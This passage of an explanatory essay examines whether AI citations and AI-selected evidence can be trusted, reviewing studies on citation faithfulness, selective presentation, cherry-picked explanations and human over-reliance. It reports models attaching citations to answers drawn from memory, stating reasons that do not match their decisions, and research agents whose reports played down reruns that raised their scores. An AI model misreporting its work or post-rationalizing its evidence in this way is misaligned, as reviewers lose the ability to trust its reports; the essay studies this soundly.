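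Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets from the pages those notes cited. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of properly supported sentences by about five percentage points, from 64.5 percent to just under 70, without lowering the quality of the reports. These percentages have standard errors of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance. The snippets also raised the share of citations that were correct and useful from 88 to 94 percent, which is somewhat stronger evidence that they helped.

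### An audit of news assistants

Ordinary users meet similar problems. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) describes a 2025 audit organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or wrong attributions) in 31 percent, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

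The average combines very different results for different products. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72 percent of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the others. It also reports that 37 percent of answers to the BBC's questions had a significant problem, down from 51 percent in the BBC's study of February 2025.

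The audit is more than a year old, and the companies have replaced their models since. The broadcasters were also judging how assistants treat journalism, including their own, while pressing regulators to act. But people graded the answers, so the audit usefully complements studies that rely on AI graders. The German broadcaster DW reports that in the BBC's earlier study, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. A false statement attributed to a respected publisher can mislead readers and harm the publisher.

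### Quoting before writing

If errors arise mainly when a model paraphrases and combines sources, it makes sense to have the model quote its evidence exactly before it writes anything else. The model first copies out passages that bear on the question and names the document each came from. A program then searches the named document for each passage and discards any passage that isn't there word for word. The model writes its text from the remaining quotations alone and attaches to each sentence the quotation it rests on. Finally, a person or a second model compares each sentence with its quotation, which takes much less time than reading the document.

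The program in the second step is essential because models alter quotations. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested whether models could pick out parents' concerns in the parents' own words. A program removed spaces, standardised the characters and searched the transcript for each quotation. It found 95 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations, but only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's and 41 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. Both of the lower figures rose to 59 percent when the program ignored punctuation. The test used only ten interviews, and the instructions didn't explicitly require exact quotations.

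Software can also prevent misquotation while the model writes. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a system that gives a document's name and a passage from it for every claim. Once the model begins a quotation, the software lets it choose only words that continue a passage in that document, so the quotation is always exact. But the model writes the claim before the quotation, so it can still select a passage to fit a claim it has already written.

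An exact quotation can also mislead by omitting context. A program would confirm that the auditor's note contains the words "half the March delivery never arrived", but the quotation leaves out the stock count that refutes them. In the tests by Hirsch and colleagues, 4 to 6 percent of extracted snippets had lost necessary context. To prevent this, *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers with unaltered passages, instructs the model to copy complete sentences or paragraphs. One version of the instructions also calls for the sentences that introduce a point and those that interpret it.

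The evidence that quoting first improves support is indirect. The snippet repair in AI-Q resembles it, and gained about five points. Repairs made after writing have been disappointing. When Chaganti had software drop, rewrite or re-cite weak claims in finished drafts, support rose, but the drafts cited fewer of the right sources. Michaels and Johnson filtered passages before writing and removed unsupported citations afterwards, and support rose from 74 to 76 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whether or not quoting first improves support, it makes the answer easier to check. The director could compare twelve sentences with twelve short quotations in a few minutes, and would need the full documents only to look for missing context.

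### What makes a citation faithful

Suppose the director checks all twelve and finds that each document supports its sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this isn't enough to establish trust. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system retrieves documents and then writes an answer with those documents in its input.) They define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. Earlier research had mostly measured whether the document supports the statement.

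They illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. One document says the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" because it read the first document, and cites it, has cited faithfully. A model that knew the answer from training and then attached the same document has post-rationalized, though its output is identical. If it attaches the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong as well as unfaithful, and a reader can notice the error by checking the document.

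Identical outputs can have different causes, so nobody can measure faithfulness just by reading the output. Researchers have to change the documents and see how the output responds. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

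### Moving a citation with four words

The planting test checks whether irrelevant material can attract a citation. A model answers a question from several documents and cites them. The researchers then copy a few words from a statement in the answer into a document that the model did not cite for it, leave the supporting document in place, and run the model again. If the citation moves to the altered document, the model seems to have matched words rather than looked for support.

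Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model cited the doctored document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

The last figure has a weakness, since the model may keep citing a document that it already cites. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured this effect by repeating the test with nothing planted. One version of the test used documents that the model had already cited elsewhere and counted any citation to them. Without the planted words, the rate was 100 percent, because the documents were chosen from those the model was already citing. With the planted words, it was 79 to 90 percent, so planting lowered the rate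 on this measure.

Khan and Bhuyan's main test avoids the problem. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, five passages per question and required exactly one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence. When the model answered again, they counted citations to the altered passage only if they were attached to the matching sentence in the new answer. Without the planted words, this count is zero. In another version, they first replaced the uncited passage with one from an unrelated question.

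| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The figures are the share of citations that moved because of the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and either difference may explain why its rate is so much lower.

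Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded correct final answers and ignored citations. None of the agents was significantly better than the original model on any dataset, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had been trained to, so it doesn't show how they cite in normal use.

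The test shows that four matching words can move a citation away from the passage that contains the evidence. It doesn't show that the model ignored the Ledger passage when it first answered, so the paper goes further than its evidence when it calls one citation in seven on NQ and HAGRID unfaithful. The model may have read that passage, taken the answer from it, and chosen the citation by a separate and cruder process. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that once the planted words are in the cartoon passage, the passage does contain the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

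Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found some direct evidence that citing can run as a separate process, in parallel to answering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones made a citation appear or vanish. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also occurred in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the signals with the most influence. Van Dort and Heuss warn that a correct answer with a citation may therefore suggest a chain of reasoning that never took place. They traced this process in only one small model, on short questions about single facts. Strengthening the signals they had identified also helped on questions that require several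 documents, but it raised how often the model cited exactly the right ones only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

### Changing a fact in the source

The other test, altering the cited information, comes closer to showing what an answer rests on. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number or date that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeats the false value has used the passages, while one that gives the original value has relied on memory. After the researchers changed the date the Seljuk Empire began from 1037 to 1866, one model still answered 1037 and cited two passages.

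Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory, depending on the model, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for a model with half a billion parameters to 13.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Among the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used a source.

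The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, shifting dates by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and shifting them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3 percent. The test partly measures a reasonable refusal to believe an absurd date. The results are also sensitive to small mistakes in the experiment. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016 Summer Olympics" at the top. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

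In ordinary use, where nobody has altered the passages, a model can answer correctly from memory, attach a passage that gives the same answer, and pass every check of whether the citation supports the claim. In the experiment, the cited passage contradicted the answer, so an attentive reader would have noticed, but four small automatic checkers did little better than chance. Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory by measuring how much the passages changed the model's confidence. Their detector did better than chance, but at best 45 percent of the claims it flagged had come from memory. They explain that it detects what a model knows rather than what it used to answer.

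All these open models are far smaller than the frontier models that companies use for research. The rise within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might rely on memory more, because they have learned more facts. But in about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported both the altered value and the correct one and flagged an apparent error in the source, which the smaller ones almost never did. This is better than silently choosing one value, and frontier models might do it more often. Customers of AI companies could run this test themselves, because replacing a value and asking again requires no access to a model's internal workings.

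The risk that an AI answers from memory is smaller in a private archive, because no model learned in training whether a manufacturer paid a particular invoice twice. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same questions without any passages. Where it could produce the value unaided, 13.2 percent of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9 percent where it could not. But even in a private archive, an AI can form a view from the first few documents it reads, or from a supplier's name, and then choose citations to fit.

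### Good reasons and real reasons

On one view, this shouldn't worry the director at all. A justification has to show that a decision is right, and it does so if the evidence is accurate, representative and strong enough, however the AI came to look at it. If a human auditor opened a file on a silly hunch and found forged invoices, nobody would discard the invoices because of the hunch. Similarly, a payment record that shows two transfers for one delivery is evidence of double payment whether the AI read it first or last. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a passage which didn't produce a claim lacks "confirmatory power".

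The opposing view starts from the director's doubt about what the answer rests on, which matters because people also use a justification to decide what to leave to the AI next. Wallat and colleagues hold that only faithful citations can lead to justified trust. They are concerned with fields such as law and medicine, where a reader may be unable to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim. A lay reader may then be reassured by believing that the AI worked from the document, and that reassurance is misplaced if it didn't.

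Good evidence is enough for an accusation that people can check, but reassurance about everyone else depends on how the AI actually searched. In the supplier case, suppose the manufacturer has 300 suppliers, and the AI recommends suspending one. The director has twelve documents about that supplier, and can judge them without knowing why the AI picked them out. She has no documents about the other 299, so if she concludes that they are probably honest, she is relying entirely on the AI's search. She would have some reason to believe this if the AI had compared invoices with deliveries, but none if it had reacted to a suspicious name, however good its evidence against the one supplier.

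Stated reasons predict behaviour to some extent. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined the reasons AI models gave for their decisions, then changed facts in the case to see whether the decisions changed as those reasons implied. When a model had justified its choice by weighing expected benefits against costs, its decision changed in the predicted direction in 59 percent of cases for o3 and 88 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. But nearly all the models' initial reasons were of this kind, so classifying them this way did little to distinguish one decision from another. Some changes had a large effect on the decisions even though the models' explanations didn't mention them. A reviewer who uses explanations to predict a model's behaviour will therefore often be right, but won't know when to expect exceptions.

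So I would not ask citations to do both jobs.

A reviewer who needs the real reasons can learn more from an experiment. The director could ask a technician to replace the supplier's name with a neutral one throughout the archive, then run the AI several times, since its output varies by chance. If it stops recommending suspension, the name mattered. Deleting the twelve cited documents would tell her less, because hundreds of others may support the same conclusion, and the AI could still reach it even if it had originally relied on those twelve. The substitution can also mislead, because an AI that notices the change, as the largest Qwen model noticed altered dates, may behave differently than it would outside a test.

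## How can true evidence mislead when someone else selects it?

The supplier memo could pass every check described so far even if the supplier is honest. How much the twelve documents prove depends on how the AI chose them.

Suppose 60 percent of a guilty supplier's records look incriminating, compared with 40 percent of an innocent supplier's, since honest firms also send muddled invoices. If someone draws a record at random and it looks incriminating, that result is 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) more likely if the supplier is guilty than if it is innocent. If ten random records all look incriminating, and they are independent, the combined result is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely if the supplier is guilty. A director who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of guilt should now put it at about 86 percent.

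Now suppose an advocate for suspension picks the ten records. Out of 1,000 records, about 600 will look incriminating if the supplier is guilty and about 400 if it is innocent, so the advocate can find ten in either case. Being shown ten incriminating records is therefore about equally likely whether the supplier is guilty or innocent, and the director should stay at 10 percent, even if these are the same ten records as before. This is *selective presentation*, showing true evidence chosen because it favours one conclusion. An AI with no bad intentions will produce much the same selection if it searches an archive for the words "charged twice".

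Advocates have less freedom to select evidence when there is little of it. The next table compares how likely guilty and innocent suppliers' files are to contain at least ten incriminating records.

| Records about the supplier | How far ten incriminating records picked by an advocate favour guilt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58 to 1 |
| 12 | 30 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.0 to 1 |

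An AI that reads more can offer weaker evidence if the reviewer sees only ten items that the AI chose. Selected evidence is strong only if an innocent supplier's file probably wouldn't contain it. An email in which the owner tells staff to bill twice is strong evidence for this reason, but double charges are less clear. If honest suppliers mistakenly charge twice for one delivery in 100, an honest firm that has made 30,000 deliveries will have about 300 double charges, and an AI could easily find twelve. If the firm had made only 200 deliveries, twelve would be hard to explain by chance.

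### Why a sceptical buyer can force disclosure

A reader who knows that an advocate chose the evidence can take account of what is missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague or silent about the number, but may not lie. If a label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty. A seller who realises that buyers think this way does best to print the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

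Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not falsify them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters. By this logic, if a memo doesn't mention refunds, the director should assume the supplier refunded everything. A developer who expected such readers would train the AI to report on refunds whenever the records helped its case.

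The result assumes, as Milgrom notes, that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. The director is in that position, with *k* equal to 12 and *N* to two million. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest piece shown.

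This buyer isn't fooled, but learns much less than a buyer who sees everything. If the weakest of the twelve documents is a disputed charge of €15, the director can infer that the archive contains little else against the supplier. If all twelve are clear double charges, she can infer very little, because a large honest supplier could also have twelve. She can draw even the first inference only if she knows that the AI showed its strongest documents.

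### When silence could mean anything

Scepticism also protects buyers less when they don't know whether the seller has anything to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

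Suppose the seller in Grossman's apple example has counted only half of the boxes, and every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely. An unlabelled box may then be one the seller never counted, and uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. The seller can therefore gain by leaving low counts off the labels. Buyers expect this, but they lower their estimate for unlabelled boxes only to about 41 apples. The seller then labels every counted box with more than 41 apples and leaves the rest unlabelled. Even if the seller has counted 90 percent of the boxes, buyers will value an unlabelled one at about 24 apples, so the seller still gains by hiding counts below that.

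When an AI's memo doesn't mention refunds, the omission is ambiguous in the same way. The AI may have found credit notes and left them out, or its search may have missed them because a sister company issued them. If the director assumed the worst about everything a memo left out, she could never act on any memo. A log of what the AI opened, kept by the software that runs it, would show whether the AI had opened any credit notes, though not whether it had understood them.

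Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that in models like Dye's, a manager has a single piece of private information, whereas real firms receive many over time. A manager with one piece can only disclose it or withhold it. An AI with two million documents can disclose a great deal and still omit the one fact that matters, so readers may not notice that it has left anything out.

Grossman's result also requires that statements take almost no effort or expense to communicate and check. He gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. In such cases, a guarantee tied to an outcome everyone can observe may replace the explanation. A lawyer who can't prove his skill can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. The company that sells the AI could promise to compensate the manufacturer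 for any suspension that an audit later overturns. The director would learn something about the company's confidence without reading another document. But the promise is worth little unless audits take place and produce clear results.

### A rule chosen before the evidence arrives

One response to selective presentation is to have the sender commit to a procedure before seeing any evidence and then report whatever the procedure produces. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can still gain by choosing the procedure.

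In one example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run but must by law report the results in full. A perfect test would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, for a total of 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. Each flagged person is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

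The judge knows how the test works and reasons correctly, but the test doesn't make her right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 of 100 cases. With the test, she is right about all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, again 70 in total. A stricter standard of proof would help her. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 percent likely, the prosecutor's best test could flag only about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones.

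In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) separate two commitments: the sender promises to disclose everything it learns, and it can also limit what it learns. Grossman's seller makes neither commitment, since he already knows what is in the box and decides how much to say. A company that sells fraud detection could disclose everything it learned and still choose a slanted rule, such as flagging any supplier that received the same payment twice in a month, which would include honest suppliers that make identical deliveries every week.

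### Choosing the criterion afterwards

A sender who doesn't commit to a criterion in advance can look at the results first and then announce one that fits. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for explanations of what would have changed a model's decision. Lumbroso proposes that an AI give this kind of explanation by stating the condition that would have reversed its choice.

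Hinns and colleagues give the example of Bob, who uses a model to decide on loans and turns Alice down. He tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so he should have given her the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher on the criterion that is supposed to decide between them.

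Bob could have avoided the contradiction by stating his criterion later. Hinns and colleagues describe a case with five possible explanations for a woman's rejection. The one with the fewest changes alters her income and gender. If the provider says it prefers the smallest overall distance between the applicant and her accepted counterpart, another explanation ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. It gives her a slightly higher income, a permanent contract and one more year of age, and leaves gender out. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor has no obvious reason to object.

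The researchers then tried this on census data, using a popular program that searches for explanations partly at random. The provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) would have found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Comparing average scores was no more reliable, since the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes than the unrestricted one in 25 of 100 matched pairs of runs. Repeating a run can show that the stated procedure gives the stated result, but the provider may have tried others without disclosing them.

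These experiments involve a dishonest provider, so they don't measure how often AI systems behave this way, but they do show how little an auditor could prove if one did. An AI could truthfully report that it is showing the twelve largest double charges, but leave out that it had also considered the most recent ones and found that they looked less serious. It could be just as selective about its reversal condition, the change that would have led it to a different recommendation. If either a refund within a month or a different supplier name would have kept the AI from recommending suspension, it could truthfully mention only the refund.

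### Models that read both sides and report one

Selection can also happen after a model has read all the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, along with evidence that people had already gathered, so a poor search could not explain a one-sided answer. The dataset's annotators had labeled all 150 claims as conflicting, a label that also covers claims that are true but selective. The models could label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or conflicting.

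Mistral Small 4 still returned "supported" or "refuted" for 21.3 percent of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra for 29.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 for 30 percent and gpt-oss-120b for 48 percent. A panel of three older models, voting by majority, did so for 18.7 percent. These rates are low partly because the instructions included a detailed description of the conflicting label, a rule against reducing mixed evidence to one side, and three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four labels, the four newer models gave one-sided verdicts on 59 to 64 percent of the claims.

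In a separate conversation, Xu asked each model whether the same evidence included passages supporting the claim and passages refuting it, and required a quotation of each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models failed a check of whether this question reliably measured recognition. In another test, when the models had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, Terra's one-sided verdicts fell from 44 to 27 and Sonnet's from 45 to 33. In about two thirds of the remaining one-sided verdicts, the model had itself listed evidence against its verdict.

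Other obvious safeguards did little or reduced accuracy on clear-cut claims. The older panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it was right about one-sided evidence, so a confidence threshold could not separate the two. In about half of the panel's errors, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. When any single model's "conflicting" vote was enough to decide the verdict, the error rate fell from 18.7 to 10 percent, but accuracy on clear-cut claims fell from 78 to 67 percent.

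All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu did not complete a planned human check of them. Some of the one-sided verdicts may be reasonable. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen) refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", which many readers would accept, though a lung patient would want to know about the qualification. The models also gave one-sided verdicts when there was too little evidence. On a second, artificially constructed dataset, three of the four did so more often than when the evidence conflicted. The models may therefore generally tend to take a side, whether the evidence is conflicting or insufficient.

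Xu's models had no side to argue for, but Epoch AI's research agents had a goal, and their reports played down or left out the reruns that had raised their scores. Xu's results suggest that better searching is not enough for the director. An AI could read the credit notes, be able to quote them if asked, and still answer only "fraud". The director would do better to ask the AI for a list of evidence on both sides than to rely on its verdict.

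### What the remedies leave open

If the manufacturer fixes the selection rule in advance, the AI can't choose a criterion to suit its conclusion. The rule might require it to show, for any supplier it accuses, the twelve largest payments without a matching delivery. But whoever writes the rule can slant it, as the prosecutor's test illustrates, so the director should ask how often the rule flags suppliers that auditors have already cleared. A fixed rule may also miss what nobody foresaw, such as refunds through a sister company. One compromise is to let the AI explore half of the deliveries freely, have it write down its accusation and a test for it, and then apply the test to the other half. The software that runs the AI should count the attempts, as with repeated training runs.

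The first calculation would work again for a random sample drawn alongside the chosen documents. If only four of ten random records look incriminating, they favour innocence by 2.25 to 1, whatever the twelve chosen documents contain. The AI must not control the draw, because it could redraw in secret until it got the sample it wanted. An innocent supplier has only a 1.2 percent chance of showing eight or more incriminating records out of ten, but an AI that kept redrawing would get such a sample after about 80 attempts on average. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring random seeds in advance for this reason. An innocent supplier can also look guilty by chance without any redrawing. If the manufacturer had 300 innocent suppliers and the AI drew ten records for each, about four suppliers would reach eight. If the AI picks a supplier because of its sample, the director therefore needs a fresh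 random sample of that supplier's records.

Random samples also tend to miss rare documents. If 300 credit notes lie among two million documents, a sample of 100 has about a 1.5 percent chance of containing any. A reviewer would learn more by drawing 20 double charges at random and tracing the money from each, including through other companies.

Showing the strongest contrary evidence helps most when a single document can settle the matter, as the stock count did for the March delivery. It reveals little about how common something is. A large archive will yield ten incriminating and ten harmless records whether the supplier is guilty or innocent, so showing both sets doesn't help a reader decide which is true. Equal lists can even make the evidence look balanced when one side has 990 records and the other has ten. The AI also has to find the contrary evidence and recognise its importance.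 If it offers only a weak objection, a reader who doesn't know of a stronger one can't tell that one exists. A second AI assigned to defend the supplier might find more, and researchers have tested this arrangement.

The director could in principle learn most from counts covering the whole archive, because the AI then can't choose which records to leave out. But the AI still decides what to count and how to label it. If it wrongly marks a third of the harmless records as incriminating, an innocent supplier's 400 incriminating records out of 1,000 become 600, the number expected from a guilty supplier. The director can detect this by reading a random sample of the records the AI marked as incriminating. She also has to check that the AI counted the right things. For example, 300 double charges are much less damning if the supplier made 30,000 deliveries and refunded 297 of the charges.

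## How well do people judge when a machine has chosen the evidence?

Random samples and lists of contrary evidence will help the director only if she reads them and changes her mind when she should. Researchers have tested people in her position by giving them AI answers, some of them wrong, with citations, quotations or explanations. Some experiments measured whether people looked at the sources or trusted the answers, and others measured whether their decisions were right.

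The main danger is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI recommendation that the reviewer would have rejected unaided. A person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without the AI, so researchers measure over-reliance by comparing groups. If people with an AI accept half of its wrong answers, and people working alone get a fifth of the same cases wrong, the first group over-relied on the AI in about 30 percent of those cases.

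### How often people open the sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge how accurate they were. The instructions didn't mention references. The students used references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent of the time. They were still satisfied with most systems, usually rating them above four out of five.

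Twelve students are too few for precise figures, and the systems date from July 2025. Mouse tracking also can't detect when someone reads a visible source name without pointing at it. But these students were asked to judge accuracy, so they had more reason to check than most users do.

A larger experiment found even less checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Its answers came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers counted it as a check when someone hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10 percent. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. The share who read a source must have been lower still, since hovering was enough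 to count.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found no sign that people make up for a low rate of checking by checking the answers most likely to be wrong. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong half of the time, and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Of these, 82 visited non-AI web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Whether they checked depended far more on habit and prior trust in chatbots than on the question. Only 1 percent of the non-AI pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

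People who visited more of these pages didn't answer more accurately. One reason may be that the researchers had the chatbot give the wrong answer that was most common in search results. For example, the chatbot named Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so five years earlier, but the elephant study is more famous, so a quick search could easily seem to support the chatbot's answer.

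Participants who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately. But individual participants did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the people who used them may have been better at the task to begin with.

General suspicion of the chatbot both helped and hurt participants. After each question, they rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was wrong, but only about a fifth of the odds when it was right. Some participants may have given a high rating because they had already found a conflicting source, but many evidently rejected correct answers from the chatbot.

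### Trust in references that lead nowhere

People may trust an answer more just because it has references, even if they don't open them. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read search answers on nine topics, such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy the answers were. Some saw answers without references, and others saw answers with references that were randomly either valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented).

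References raised trust, and invalid ones raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. When each of the nine topics was analyzed separately, the effect was statistically significant for only three (jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation). People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the AI's answer alone, so the references prompted some checking.

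Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the model was in each passage. The highlighting reduced trust even when it showed high confidence in some passages. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to add references and leave out the highlighting, whether or not this helps users find mistakes.

Ding and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they showed some participants random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five, but they trusted random citations less than valid ones. The two results may differ because a random web address is often obviously unrelated to the question, whereas an invented reference can look right.

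Ding and colleagues state that even random citations increased trust. But answers with random citations that people had checked averaged a rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking seems to have removed the added trust, although the people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Neither experiment shows how often people made a wrong decision because of a citation. Trusting a correct answer does no harm, even if its citation is broken. To find out whether evidence selected by an AI improves decisions, researchers need cases where they know the right decision.

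### Debt cases with exact quotations

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors there, and only 6 percent of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company can request a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a defence from the other side. The court's staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. They have about four minutes for each file, which averages about 55 pages.

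The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors the company should have corrected first.

They then built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within the four-year time limit. For each requirement, the software retrieves up to ten pages of the file. A language model, GPT-4.1, first quotes its evidence, and a program checks the quotations. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with citations. The user sees the quotations beside the recommendation and can open the page each one came from.

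In a test of the assistant, 66 law students each received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. All of them used the same checklist, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three trained annotators who had read the file. The comparison uses 204 case reviews per group, or 408 in total. That is about half of the 792 that 66 students would produce by reviewing 12 cases each, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

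With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent. The students also took 25.9 percent less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The table shows accuracy and the number of defects found, with the defect counts calculated from the rates Worledge and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Defects found alone | Defects found with assistant |
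|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Proof of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
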